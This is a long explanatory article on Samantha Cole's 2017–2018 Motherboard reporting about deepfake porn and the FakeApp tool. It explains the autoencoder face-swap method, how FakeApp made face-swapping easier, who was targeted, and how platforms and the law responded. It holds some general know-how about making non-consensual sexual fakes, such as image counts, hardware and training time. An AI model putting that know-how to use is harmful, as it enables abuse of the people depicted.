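# Samantha Cole's 2018 reporting on FakeApp and the spread of deepfake tools

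## What had Samantha Cole reported before FakeApp appeared?

A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with machine learning so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. In early 2018 the word mostly meant pornography made by face-swapping, which replaces the face in existing footage, frame by frame, with another person's. It came from the username of an anonymous Reddit user, "deepfakes", who posted the first such videos in late 2017. Samantha Cole, a journalist at Motherboard, VICE's technology section, wrote the first in-depth article about him that December. Six weeks later, on 24 January 2018, she published "We Are Truly Fucked: Everyone Is Making AI-Generated Fake Porn Now", about FakeApp, a free Windows program that let people who could not write code make face-swapped videos.

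Cole covers sexuality, the adult industry and AI. She was an assistant editor at Motherboard when the story broke and later became a senior editor there. She wrote *How Sex Changed the Internet and the Internet Changed Sex* (2022) and founded the news site 404 Media in 2023 with Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg and Joseph Cox.

### The December 2017 article

The story started with a tip. In a 2018 radio interview, Science Friday's *The Reality-Distorting Tools Of The Future*, Cole said someone on Twitter had noticed a Reddit user putting celebrities' faces onto porn performers' bodies. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* gives a more detailed account from a colleague at the time, who was waiting for a train to the Vice office when a direct message arrived with a short clip from the start of a porn video. In the clip, a woman with the face of Gal Gadot, the star of *Wonder Woman*, lay on a bed talking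 to the camera.

"Deepfakes" posted his work openly in r/CelebFakes, a Reddit forum where people had for years shared still photographs of porn performers with famous women's faces pasted on. Cole wrote to him there. He answered only in Reddit's private messages and only for a short while, she recalled in *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018), an essay for VICE magazine and its sister publication Broadly. She guessed that what he had made grew too big for his comfort.

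On 11 December 2017 Cole published *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*. It opens with the Gadot video, which showed, in Cole's words, "barely her own face". A close look exposed the fake, because a box sometimes appeared around the face with the original picture showing through, and the mouth and eyes did not quite match the words the performer was speaking. But Cole found it believable at a glance, and she thought some of the user's other videos were more convincing. She was struck that one person had apparently done this alone, when the nearest comparison was a film studio's digital effects. She concluded that the world was close to a point where "it's trivially easy to fabricate believable videos" of people doing things they never did.

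Cole's colleague at 404 Media says the clip was shockingly realistic for 2017, but nobody in the office thought Gadot had made an adult film, because that was so unlikely. The clip harmed her whether or not it fooled anyone.

The user declined to tell Cole who he was. He described himself as a programmer interested in machine learning, not a professional researcher. He said he built his software with free, open-source machine-learning libraries and took his pictures of the actresses from public sources such as image searches and online video. Cole had to take most of this on trust because the account was anonymous. His method can be checked, however, because he published the code and researchers later described it.

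She also asked whether he had thought about consent, revenge porn and blackmail. He replied that people could use any technology for evil and that nobody could prevent it. He compared his work to the film *Furious 7*, whose makers had digitally recreated the actor Paul Walker after his death. The only difference he saw was how many people could now do it, and he did not think it "a bad thing for more average people" to take up machine-learning research. But unlike a studio, which negotiates with an actor or the actor's family, "deepfakes" had asked nobody for permission.

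The two performers Cole interviewed talked about consent. Grace Evangeline told her that people in pornography were used to seeing their work copied to free sites without permission, but that she had never seen anything like this. She said that faking a sex scene with a celebrity took away that person's consent and was wrong. Cole also showed the Gadot video to Alia Janine, who had retired after 15 years in the sex industry. Janine found it disturbing. She thought it showed that some men see women as objects to manipulate, and that it disrespected the performers in the original film as much as the actresses. In her Broadly essay, Cole recalled a performer who also saw the videos as a violation of property, because others were stealing and abusing the work of people who worked hard to make a living in porn. Each face-swapped video of this kind put one woman's face on another's body, and neither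 woman had agreed to it.

Cole asked Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, for a technical opinion. "This is no longer rocket science," he told her. Such forgeries had long been possible, but they had taken a lot of money and visual-effects professionals, and now a single programmer with recent hardware could make one. Two months later, Siwei Lyu, who studies digital forgeries at the University at Albany, made a similar point on Science Friday, saying that older methods had needed special equipment and artistic training, while the new algorithms needed neither. Champandard wanted a loud public debate, followed by work on detection and internet policy. He also predicted that within a few months people would be unable to tell forgeries from real footage.

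### When the videos got a forum of their own

Accounts of how r/deepfakes began disagree. According to Know Your Meme's *Deepfakes*, the user "deepfakes" founded it himself on 2 November 2017. Timothy Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford, gives the same date, and Complex (2018) also names the user as the founder. But according to Motherboard's own account, in Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), he posted in r/CelebFakes, and his fans set up r/deepfakes in the weeks after the December article.

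Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) collected 1,256 threads from r/deepfakes for *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*. The oldest dates from 14 December 2017, three days after Cole's article, and they call December the forum's first month of activity. Their archive is incomplete, so earlier posts may exist. Someone may have registered the forum in November and hardly anyone used it until the article came out, which would make both dates right, but that is a guess. Either way, most users seem to have arrived after Cole's report, and some probably came because of it.

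### How the face swap worked

People had long swapped faces by hand in Photoshop, and more automated systems appeared between 2004 and 2008, according to Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*. What "deepfakes" added was a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The computer sets these numbers itself during training, by repeatedly running the network on example pictures and changing the numbers slightly after each round to reduce the error.

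The user told Cole that he could generate millions of distorted versions of one face from a few hundred pictures, and that he trained the network to turn each distorted version back into the original face. He said that if he then put in a picture of somebody else, the network processed it like another distorted picture and turned it into the face it had trained on.

Researchers who later examined the method describe it a little differently, starting with the autoencoder, a network in two halves. The encoder compresses a picture into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) reports that the encoder in the original version reduced each small picture of a face from 12,288 numbers to 1,024. With only a twelfth of the space, the encoder cannot simply copy the picture.

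The trick was to train two autoencoders together, one for each person, and make them share a single encoder. Call the encoder E. Let *s* be the person whose face will appear in the fake and *t* the person in the existing footage, and give each a decoder, Dₛ and Dₜ. Training pushes the network towards two results:

Dₛ(E(xₛ)) ≈ xₛ and Dₜ(E(xₜ)) ≈ xₜ

Here xₛ and xₜ are pictures of the two people. Each decoder therefore gets practice at drawing one face and no other. The swap consists of crossing the wires. The maker runs a picture of *t* through the shared encoder and then through the decoder for *s*:

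Dₛ(E(xₜ)) = the fake

The resulting face looks like *s* but has the expression, angle and lighting of *t*. Afchar and colleagues offer only an intuition for why this works. They suggest that because both people share one encoder, its short list tends to hold what varies from picture to picture, such as light, position and expression, while the permanent features of each face end up in that person's decoder.

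During training, the computer compares each rebuilt picture only with its own original, so the maker does not need photographs of the two people making the same expression.

The two explanations are fairly consistent, though the user's summary to Cole left out the second decoder. In both, part of the network can draw only one face, whatever the input. The distortions also fit the researchers' explanation. Mirsky and Lee note that at least one later tool trained on randomly warped faces, which helped it fit a person's features to heads of other shapes.

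Cole's article also linked the method to research at the chipmaker Nvidia. In a Reddit thread, "deepfakes" had compared his algorithm to one from Nvidia that could turn a summer scene into a winter one. Motherboard later added a correction about the Nvidia research. This research was probably *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (2017), which assumes that two matching images, such as a street in sunshine and the same street in rain, share one code from which a network can recover both. The idea clearly resembles a shared encoder, but it is only a resemblance, and Afchar and colleagues point out that no academic publication had presented the face-swapping method itself.

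The design also explains some of the videos' faults. Compressing a face into so few numbers loses fine detail, so the results tended to look blurry. Using more numbers restored the detail but also kept the shape of the original performer's face, which made the likeness worse. When something passed in front of the face, the program could leave a large smear or a doubled outline, or fail to replace the face at all. The box that Cole saw around Gadot's face seems related to these errors.

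Over the following weeks, Cole watched hours of such clips, most of them silent and a few seconds long. She wrote in her Broadly essay that the good ones were fairly believable, particularly at low resolution. The bad ones were blurred and twisted, but their makers posted them anyway so others could learn from the mistakes.

### What still limited the method

In December 2017, making a deepfake required a working knowledge of machine learning, because there was no finished program to download. It also took time and a reasonably good computer. Champandard told Cole that an ordinary consumer graphics card, which draws the images in video games and also suits the arithmetic of neural networks, could do the work in hours, while a computer's main processor would take days. Afchar and colleagues similarly report that a realistic result takes several days on conventional processors.

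The original technique needed separate training for every pair of people, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*. Changing the victim or the performer meant training again for hours or days. Later methods could handle faces they had never been trained on.

"Deepfakes" said the method also needed hundreds of pictures of each person, and Cole gave the same number when she looked back in 2023 in Giddy's *Between the Pages*. This requirement is probably one reason the first targets were film stars and singers, whose faces are all over the internet from many angles.

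Cole did not think other people would stay protected for long. She wrote in December that it was easy to imagine an amateur programmer making a sex tape of someone they wanted to harass. Many people were already building large collections of pictures of themselves, she added, citing the 24 billion selfies that users had uploaded to Google Photos in 2015 and 2016.

That figure comes from Sabharwal (2016), *Google Photos*, a company blog post for the service's first birthday, and counts the times Google's software had labelled a picture as a selfie. The same post gives 200 million monthly users, or an average of about 120 selfies each, which is not far below what the method required. The figure shows that ordinary people had photographed themselves often enough to become targets, but Google Photos is mainly private storage, and a stranger could not have reached most of those pictures. A harasser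 would more likely have taken photographs from a public social media account or a former partner's phone.

The need for programming skill was the first of these limits to disappear. Another anonymous Reddit user, "deepfakeapp", announced FakeApp on 8 January 2018, according to Know Your Meme.

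## What did the January 2018 article say, and how much easier did FakeApp make face-swapping?

Cole's second article came out on 24 January 2018, a little over two weeks after the FakeApp announcement. Her December article had covered one man's hobby, but she now reported that the making of fake porn had "exploded" and that the results were "increasingly convincing", in a passage quoted in ShortList's *Face-swap porn is now a thing and it's truly terrifying*. According to the summary in Naked Security's *AI fake porn could cast any of us*, a post on the security company Sophos's news blog, she also reported that thousands of people were making the videos, that the tools were free, and that written instructions took novices through the whole process.

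In the six weeks between the two articles, r/deepfakes grew to about 15,000 members, according to The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by AI* (2018). Members had added many more celebrities to the handful from December, and some had begun trying the technique on virtual-reality porn. The clips had also spread beyond Reddit. Naked Security describes one with Emma Watson's face on a celebrity porn site that also posts stolen nude photographs. The site called it a never-before-seen video from a private collection and wrote that it "appears" to show her. Unlike people on r/deepfakes, visitors to that site might not have known the video was fake.

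The article also gave political examples, including a video in which a user had combined Argentina's president, Mauricio Macri, with Adolf Hitler. Naked Security and The Next Web describe the clip as using video of Hitler himself, but ShortList identifies it as a scene from the film *Downfall*, in which the actor Bruno Ganz plays him. If so, viewers were unlikely to mistake it for news footage. The Next Web's other political example was a woman who sat in Catalonia's parliament, whose face a user had put into a porn video.

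Cole ended by warning that an easy program for faking sex videos, revenge porn and political speeches, improving at this pace, "could have society-changing impacts in the ways we consume media". Quiplash (2018) quotes the warning in *AI-Generated Fake/Revenge Porn is Becoming Increasingly Easy to Do*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. Other outlets took up the concern about media, including Engadget, whose *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (2018) presented artificial video as the next fake-news threat. On MetaFilter, a reader called googly objected that the most immediate result would be a depressingly familiar one, another tool for harassing and humiliating women.

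### What Deborah Johnson thought was new

People had long forged pictures and film, so Cole asked Deborah Johnson, an emeritus professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia's engineering school, what had changed. Johnson acknowledged that fakes were becoming more believable, but said people had not been able to tell what was real before, either. She thought the difference was that "it's now available to everybody, or will be", which she called destabilizing because it undermined trust.

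Johnson's argument does not depend on the fakes getting better. When only a film studio can forge a convincing video, viewers can reasonably assume that a random clip is real. That assumption gets weaker as more people become able to make such forgeries. But Johnson did expect the quality to improve until nobody could tell a fake from the real thing.

In the MetaFilter thread, a reader called chrchr pointed out that easy photo editing had not ruined photographic evidence, because most forgeries were amateurish and people had learned to trust pictures from reputable agencies more than others. Another reader, NoxAeternum, had already given a reasonable answer to this objection, which was that a malicious fake only has to pass for real long enough to do damage.

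Johnson's "or will be" means she was not claiming that everybody could already do this. The article also included a similar caution about quality. IBTimes UK reports that Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had told Motherboard the year before that people could still spot the fakes because the faces did not match seamlessly. He expected faultless, easy tools to be widespread in a year or two.

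### The developer of FakeApp

Cole also corresponded by email with the developer, "deepfakeapp", who told her that the current version was a good start and that he hoped to streamline it in the coming days and weeks. Eventually he wanted people to be able to choose a video, download a neural network for a particular face from a public library, and swap the faces "with the press of one button". Naked Security reported that this would arrive within weeks, but he had given that timeframe only for streamlining the app and had set no date for the one-button version.

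The technology news site The Register interviewed him on the day Cole's article appeared, and Zeus News' *FYI* reproduces the report. Asked why he had made a program with such obvious potential for abuse, he said he wanted to bring face-swapping to "users who don't necessarily have a tech background". He accepted that some people would misuse it and thought it was impossible to stop them. But he was optimistic that the community would mostly go on doing "creative, innovative, and positive work, as they have so far".

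The phrase "so far" is hard to reconcile with what was on the forum. jjwiseman, a MetaFilter reader who had looked through r/deepfakes that week, guessed that about 95 per cent of the community's motivation was putting celebrities' faces on porn. Some of the work was harmless, including a running joke about putting Nicolas Cage into every film. The developer's favourite was a remake of the young Princess Leia from the *Star Wars* film *Rogue One*, which he considered almost identical to the studio's digital version, though as the developer he was not a neutral judge.

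Reports differ on how well "deepfakeapp" knew "deepfakes", the user whose method he had packaged. The Next Web calls the two unconnected. The Register reports that "deepfakeapp" said he was not "deepfakes", but that the two appeared to have collaborated to some degree. Neither outlet explains how it knew. "Deepfakes" had already published his code, so another programmer could have built FakeApp on it without speaking to him.

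The sources have a smaller disagreement about the release date. Know Your Meme gives 8 January, citing the developer's Reddit announcement. Cole, in her later essay for Vice, gives mid-January and credits people in the deepfake forums generally, not one developer. The announcement is better evidence than a recollection from later that year, though the program may well have taken a week to catch on.

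### The work before and after FakeApp

FakeApp ran the same kind of face swap as before, but the user had to do less of the work by hand.

| Stage | Before FakeApp | With FakeApp |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the software | Install the programming language Python and supporting packages, then work from published code | Install one Windows program, plus Nvidia's software for its graphics cards |
| Gathering pictures | Find hundreds of pictures of each person | Still find hundreds or thousands of pictures; the program turns them into training data |
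| Training | Run the code for hours on a suitable graphics card, or for days without one | Start the training from the program and wait for hours; an Nvidia card is required |
| Producing the video | Run more code to replace the face in every frame | The program replaces the faces; the user adjusts the result and often tries again |

FakeApp made the biggest difference at the setup stage. According to its documentation, which both Naked Security and Zeus News quote, users could complete the whole process "without the need to install Python and other dependencies or parse code". Dependencies are other software that a program needs in order to run, and getting the right versions to work together can defeat a beginner before the program even starts. With FakeApp, someone who had never seen code could make a first attempt at face-swapping.

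Cole recalled in her Vice essay that gaming and photo-editing enthusiasts on the forums would walk newcomers through every problem. What she described as the spread of an easy tool was therefore partly due to free technical support, and a beginner probably needed both the program and the help.

Gathering the pictures remained tedious. Cole told NPR (2018) that politicians, like celebrities, had enough public images to be easy targets. Other people were vulnerable too, because, as The Register's reporter pointed out, a home movie could supply enough frames. Video usually has about 30 frames a second, or about 1,800 a minute. Many of these would be nearly identical and so less useful for training, but a few minutes of varied footage might well have been enough.

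Forum members were also starting to share the work. On 30 January, according to Know Your Meme, they opened r/facesets, a separate forum for exchanging ready-made collections of face pictures. A new user targeting a popular actress might then not have had to gather any pictures. This would not have helped someone targeting a colleague or a former partner, whose pictures no stranger had collected.

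FakeApp did little to shorten the wait. Cole estimated that the entire process, from preparing the pictures to converting the last frame, took "eight to 12 hours if done correctly". Champandard's estimate in December had also been in hours, so the program seems to have reduced what users had to learn much more than it reduced computing time. Most of those hours were computing time, though, and a user could presumably leave the program running overnight. The contrast with faking video by hand was more dramatic. Jjwiseman worked out that faking a ten-minute video that way would once have taken 18,000 times as much effort as faking one photograph, because it has about that many frames. He thought somebody could now make a fake porn video of a politician in a day.

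The qualifier "if done correctly" matters because users often failed. The Register reported that one convincing Katy Perry clip apparently took two attempts, which could mean a full day of computing by Cole's estimate. The same report shows a badly blurred face from a user who hadn't trained the network for long enough, and describes many threads in which people asked how to sharpen a face or line up the eyebrows. FakeApp could run the process for beginners, but they had to judge for themselves whether their pictures were good enough and when to stop training.

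The one-button plan would have removed most of the remaining work. If users could download a network already trained on a face, they would not need to collect pictures of that person or train from nothing. But the developer's short description did not mention that each pair of people needed its own training. A downloaded network would have been trained with somebody else's footage, so a user with a new video would probably have had to train it further to get a good result. Swapping faces with one button required a method that worked on faces it had not been trained on, which FakeApp did not have.

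### A hidden cost for the users

In February 2018, some users regretted installing FakeApp, which came from an anonymous developer. Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes FakeApp tool (briefly) includes cryptominer* (2018) reports that version 2.2 contained a cryptocurrency miner, code that uses a computer's processing power to earn digital money. The miner ran only during training. One user pointed out that people would not notice the extra load because training already pushed the graphics card hard.

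After a day of angry posts, the developer removed the feature. He said it had been a voluntary donation feature worth about $10 a week, that he had announced it in the program, and that he was not trying to make a profit. He admitted he had forgotten to mention it in the list of changes on his website. Users complained that it switched itself back on whenever they restarted the program, which he called an oversight affecting all the settings.

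The money was trivial, and the Malwarebytes report contains no sign that the program stole anything. But the episode showed how much users were trusting FakeApp. It was attractive because nobody had to read any code to use it, which also meant that most users had no practical way of checking what it did.

### Was "everyone" making them?

Cole's headline, "Everyone Is Making AI-Generated Fake Porn Now", was obviously an exaggeration, and even Naked Security's summary of the article refers to thousands. The available figures measure interest in deepfakes much better than they measure production.

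About 15,000 people had subscribed to r/deepfakes when the article came out, and The Register reported more than 17,000 that same week. By the time Reddit banned the forum on 7 February, Vice put the number of subscribers at nearly 90,000, and Farokhmanesh (2018), in *Deepfakes Are Disappearing From Parts of the Web*, put it at over 90,000. The forum grew roughly sixfold in two weeks while news outlets around the world were reporting on it, so many of the new subscribers had probably joined out of curiosity after reading about deepfakes.

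Because subscribing to a Reddit forum takes one click, the subscriber total included people who only watched, people who disapproved, and no doubt a few journalists. It could also miss deepfake makers who never subscribed or who worked elsewhere. The subscriber count for r/fakeapp, the forum about the program itself, may be a better guide to the number of FakeApp users in January. Know Your Meme puts it at more than 2,500 that month. Timmerman and colleagues' incomplete archive of r/deepfakes threads is a weaker guide, since many threads on such a forum are questions or comments, not finished videos.

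The developer gave the largest figure, claiming about 120,000 downloads by March. The New York Times published *Here Come the Fake Videos, Too* (2018) that month, and its writer had tried face-swapping on himself. Nobody outside could check the developer's figure, and the number of downloads could differ from the number of users. Anyone who downloaded a new version would be counted again, while copies passed between friends would not be counted. Some downloaders must have found that they had the wrong graphics card, or given up after a night's training produced a blurred face. Others, like the *Times* writer, may have wanted to swap their own face and had no interest in porn.

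Cole later qualified the claim. "Everyone could, but not everyone would," she wrote in her Vice essay, adding that the only things in the way were "a good computer and a high tolerance for failure". She also narrowed the group to fake-porn enthusiasts, writing that it soon seemed as if all of them were making videos, with varying success. This fits the figures much better than the headline does. Even "could" overstated access a little, since FakeApp needed a Windows computer with an Nvidia card, though plenty of people already owned one for playing games. It did not take many makers to supply an audience of 90,000.

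## Who was targeted, and how did users, platforms and Cole respond?

By 26 January 2018, two days after Cole's article about FakeApp, Motherboard had published a follow-up on users who wanted to make deepfake porn of classmates, former girlfriends and friends, using pictures from the women's social media accounts. According to Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn*, some revenge-porn sites had already been doing something similar by hand.

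### Private women

IBTimes UK reports that one person in a deepfake chat room claimed to have used easily available software to copy hundreds of pictures from a classmate's Instagram and Facebook pages. It also describes a Reddit user who wanted to make a video of an ex-girlfriend and had "a lot of good photos" of her, but no high-quality footage. Another user, on the chat service Discord, warned that the method only really worked for simple videos without much head movement, according to the same article.

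According to Motherboard, the first person, an anonymous user, also claimed to have already made a "pretty good" face-swap of the classmate from about 380 pictures. The second message only asked for help, as did a man in another Reddit thread who wanted to make a fake of his crush. Two readers described that thread the same day in a MetaFilter discussion started by Quiplash. Jjwiseman saw a single comment suggesting that this might be a bad idea, which other users had downvoted until it was hidden. Skwirl, who seems to have looked a few hours later, found a couple of objections with positive scores, but the comments explaining how to make the fake were far more popular.

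Two other accounts mention finished videos, but neither describes a particular one. Engadget says people were already using an app to make videos of women they knew, and the page for a Vice podcast says Reddit users shared fakes of "their high school girlfriends" and other private citizens. People had good reasons to keep such videos to themselves, so nobody knows how many there were.

In her 2018 essay for Vice, Cole describes speaking to a minor YouTube celebrity who could barely hold back tears when asked how she had learned that her face was in a deepfake. The woman's audience, children of middle-school age, had come across the videos and wanted to know whether it was really her. She had supplied plenty of footage of her face by regularly talking to a camera, even though she was not a film star.

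By the end of the year, people were selling deepfakes made to order. The Washington Post reported, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) also carried, that a growing number of deepfakes showed women far from the public eye, whom anonymous users described as coworkers, classmates and friends. Several sellers said the going rate was about $20, and their customers did not need to own a graphics card or run FakeApp overnight. HuffPost later interviewed six women who had been put into porn without their consent, and reported that even a few public photos or videos could now make someone a target.

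### What the defenders argued

The fullest defence of r/deepfakes came from a user called Gravity_Horse, whom Naked Security quotes. He first conceded to critics that the community's work was "derogatory, vulgar, and blindsiding to the women" in the videos. But he thought it better for "benign porn creators" to develop the technology than for hackers to use it exclusively for manipulation and blackmail.

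This argument has some merit, because if blackmailers had developed face-swapping in secret, their first victims would have faced a public that did not know such videos were possible. Because "deepfakes" published his code, researchers could study the method and work on detecting it. FakeApp's developer also told the Daily Dot that he would never try to get around detection software, because he considered it "profoundly unethical" to pass the videos off as real.

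Naked Security's writer asked why malicious people would ignore a free app that suited them so well. Releasing the app to hobbyists also made it available to blackmailers. Openness is a much stronger argument for publishing code, which researchers can read, than for releasing a finished program to people who can't read code. Nobody needed to use a non-consenting woman to demonstrate the technique, since the Nicolas Cage clips demonstrated it well.

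Both "deepfakes" and "deepfakeapp" had said misuse was impossible to prevent. A MetaFilter reader called roystgnr argued more technically that a ban would amount to banning some mathematics, because programmers had already recreated the software from scratch several times and anyone could copy it as easily as a pirated song. Another reader, called straight, asked whether outlawing murder meant banning some physics.

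Roystgnr was right that nobody could eliminate the software. But a law or a website's rules can forbid making and posting certain videos without forbidding the program, and may reduce the harm even if people sometimes break them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study that sets out to map the technologies behind such images, cites a 2025 404 Media report whose headline called one site's ban on content showing real people a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual AI porn.

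Gravity_Horse also pointed to Photoshop, which had been around for years without flooding the courts with fake evidence. Burkell and Gosse (2019), in *Nothing new here*, also do not blame the basic technology. They blame the online culture in which people use it, which objectifies women and uses their bodies against them. But this doesn't help the defenders, because if deepfakes continued what people had been doing with Photoshop, the older pictures had also used women's faces without permission.

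### Would deniability protect victims?

His last argument was that revenge porn would become less effective as fakes became common, because "If anything can be real, nothing is real." A woman whose former partner had posted a genuine sex tape could say it was a deepfake. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at the University of Miami who helped write American laws against non-consensual porn, accepted a weak version of this argument. In Rolling Stone's *Face-Swapping Porn*, she called the chance to dispute every video a "tiny upside" of a world that nobody should celebrate.

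The women's own accounts don't support the argument's assumption that such videos do harm mainly because people believe them. The Washington Post described a woman who found her face on the body of a young porn actress, in a clip that strangers were passing around online. She knew it was fake and still felt nauseous and mortified. "I feel violated," she said. She worried about whether her family and colleagues would realise it was fake, but also about whether it would change how they thought of her. The YouTube celebrity could truthfully tell her viewers that she was not in the videos, but by then the children had already seen them.

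A later case, involving someone who made such images, suggests the same thing. After a streamer on the video site Twitch admitted paying to see AI-generated sexual images of his colleagues, the person who made the images reportedly took them down and called them "immoral". The Daily Beast quotes an apology, apparently by the creator, that mentions some streamers' reactions as one reason. The argument was about consent, and it hardly mattered whether anyone had believed the images were real.

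The audience's behaviour also supports this, since people who subscribed to a forum called r/deepfakes knew the clips were fake and wanted to watch them anyway. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* argues that such clips convince nobody that an actress filmed a sex scene, but still treat women as interchangeable.

These few cases can't show how often a denial helps, though a believable one might well save somebody's job. But people who are not victims can also claim that a real recording is fake. On MetaFilter, one reader expected this to help Donald Trump disown the recording in which he boasted about grabbing women, and another feared that videos of police killings would persuade even fewer people. A third pointed out that Trump already got the benefit of the doubt, while most victims of revenge porn did not and could lose their jobs.

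### The bans of early 2018

Discord acted first among the large platforms. On Friday 26 January, it closed a user-created group that was spreading the videos (Sophos News, 2018). Business Insider's *Discord just shut down a chat group dedicated to sharing porn videos* reports that this happened shortly after its reporter contacted the company. Discord said it applied its existing rule against non-consensual pornography, which meant instantly shutting down the group and permanently banning the users.

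Gfycat, where many Reddit users uploaded their clips, also began deleting them in January. Its terms of service already let it remove anything it found "objectionable". The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) had reported the removals by 31 January. Twitter and Pornhub announced bans in early February. Sophos News quotes Twitter as saying it would suspend the original poster of any intimate media "produced or distributed without the subject's consent". The word "produced" matters because a deepfake can violate consent before anyone shares it.

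Reddit was slower to respond, even though deepfakes had started there. According to Vice, some members of r/deepfakes thought their forum was safe because the videos were hosted on other sites. Reddit's rules already banned nude or sexual images "taken or posted without their permission", as Dazed noted on 1 February. It was less clear whether that covered a woman's face taken from a public photograph and placed on a performer's body.

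On 7 February, at about 1 p.m. Eastern time, Reddit closed the forum and split its old rule into two, one on sexual content involving minors and one on involuntary pornography. The second now covered images created without the subject's permission, "including depictions that have been faked". Spivak (2019) quotes this wording in *"Deepfakes": The Newest Way to Commit One of the Oldest Crimes*, an article in a Georgetown law journal.

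Reddit also applied the new rule to older methods, shutting r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, a similar forum for Photoshopped pictures of YouTubers. By banning both Photoshop fakes and deepfakes, Reddit in effect agreed with the defenders that the two were alike. But it left up r/FakeApp, the forum about the program, because it did not feature pornography. The tool remained easy to find, and people from r/deepfakes were already setting up their own Discord channels and websites.

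The Week reports that Reddit planned to enforce its rules by relying on "first-party reports" to identify such images. This put much of the work on the women, who had to discover the fakes before they could report them.

Gfycat promised a more ambitious response using two automated tools, one to recognise faces in clips and the other to search the web for higher-resolution versions of the same footage. Six months after the first removals, Vice's *Gfycat’s AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn’t Working* found well-known fakes of Scarlett Johansson, Maisie Williams and Taylor Swift still at their original addresses. The company said that it had introduced the tools after those uploads, and that checking more than 40 million older items would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gfycat deleted the clips the reporter sent it, but a new upload of one of them was still online several hours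 later, which the company's explanation does not account for.

Gfycat expected its system to work because deepfakes usually showed celebrities, who have many pictures online for the system to compare. The tools would probably have done even less for a classmate, who would have fewer pictures online.

Pornhub did no better than the others, according to an April 2018 BuzzFeed investigation cited by Spivak, which called the violations there "especially flagrant". That September, Google began letting people ask it to block search results that falsely showed them nude or in a sexual situation. This made fakes harder to find but did not remove the videos themselves.

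### Why lawyers expected little help from the law

Most American revenge porn laws treated the offense as a violation of privacy. Franks told Wired that these laws would not help against face-swapped videos, according to InsideHook's *Law Can’t Help When People Put Your Face on Porn*. In such a video, the body belongs to a performer who chose to appear on film, and the face may come from a public photograph. The video humiliates the woman whose face it shows, but it does not reveal anything private about her.

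Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, told the same magazine that the videos fell "through the cracks". She saw problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, "because it's not their real body". Stanford CIS's *People Can Put Your Face on Porn* quotes her and adds that removing the videos could count as censorship.

A woman might still sue for defamation, but that usually requires a false claim of fact. A MetaFilter reader, andrewpcone, doubted that someone who posted a video on a forum called "deepfakes" was misleading anybody about what it was. An honest label could therefore protect the maker in court while doing little to help the woman. She would also have to find out that the video existed, as Engadget noted, and then identify an anonymous maker. In Britain, the solicitor Luke Patel told IBTimes UK that victims could try libel or data protection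 law, but libel could be expensive and the law was too slow. He thought the responsibility lay with the platforms.

Legal scholars disagreed about what to do. Spivak concluded that the First Amendment ruled out regulating the technology itself and looked for remedies in existing law, including defamation, privacy, copyright and the right of publicity, which protects people against others exploiting their name or likeness. Harris (2019), in *Deepfakes*, thought several existing civil claims and the recent revenge-porn laws could not deal with published fakes of people who were not famous, and wanted Congress to make publishing them a federal crime. The disagreement matters most for private women, such as students, who usually can't afford lawyers and whose likenesses lack the obvious market value of an actress's.

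Parker Higgins of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told Vice that the only "surefire" protection against deepfakes was to keep one's pictures away from other people, and that for most people "that ship has sailed". He added that nobody had to leave the internet completely, because the method still needed a lot of images.

### Cole's essay and the turn to politics

In June 2018 Cole published the essay that contains the YouTube celebrity's story. In it, she complained that major news outlets had "blitzed straight past sex and consent" to the topic of fake news. She wrote that once reporters were asking what would happen if someone faked a video of Trump launching nuclear weapons, they had stopped dealing with how deepfakes began.

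Cole thought it explained a lot that the videos came from male-dominated forums where people had long traded women's pictures, including lookalike porn and photographs taken secretly in public. Members discussed a woman's face as a dataset with an ideal training time, and in her view most of them saw women as "interchangeable body parts". Her description of them as men who saw no harm in this is too sweeping, since Gravity_Horse admitted that the practice was degrading, though he went on defending it.

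Cole had raised the subject of politics herself, in the final warning of her January article and in her remark to NPR that politicians would be easy targets. She argued that people could discuss fake news and access to AI, but only after acknowledging that men had developed the technique to do what they liked with women's bodies.

The coverage partly supports her view. The title of the Rolling Stone article, "Face-Swapping Porn: How a Creepy Internet Trend Could Threaten Democracy", makes the same jump from porn to politics. HuffPost also found that public discussion had centred on possible political problems, although deepfakes were already hurting women. But in March 2018, Henry, Powell and Flynn's *AI can now create fake porn, making revenge porn even more complicated* still discussed FakeApp as a problem of sexual abuse.

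There was a reasonable case for the political focus too. In February 2018 Citron and another law professor, Robert Chesney, listed forgeries that could do great damage before anyone exposed them. Their examples, which Spivak quotes, include soldiers appearing to murder civilians, a candidate appearing to reveal a crime just before an election, and officials appearing to announce a missile strike on Los Angeles. One such video might start a riot before a correction came out the next day. Even if each forgery was unlikely, governments and news organisations needed time to prepare.

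The fear had some basis. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, said Russian propagandists had crudely Photoshopped him into pictures and spliced his speeches so that he seemed to say things he never had. People who already did this by hand would presumably welcome better software. Citron had discussed the women's legal problems with Wired only weeks earlier, so someone could worry about national security and still care about the women.

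Sexual and political deepfakes also overlap. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* names Michelle Obama among the women in the forum's videos, and a sexual fake of a woman in public life can be an attack on her politics as well as her body. But Cole was right that the sexual fakes deserved attention first, because the YouTube celebrity's viewers had already seen fakes of her, while the political disasters were still only possibilities in 2018.

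### Did naming FakeApp help it spread?

In her January article, Cole told a large audience about a free program and named it, so anyone who wanted it could search for it. The forum grew about sixfold over the next two weeks. The Next Web had already noted that the trend "picked up even more momentum" after her December story.

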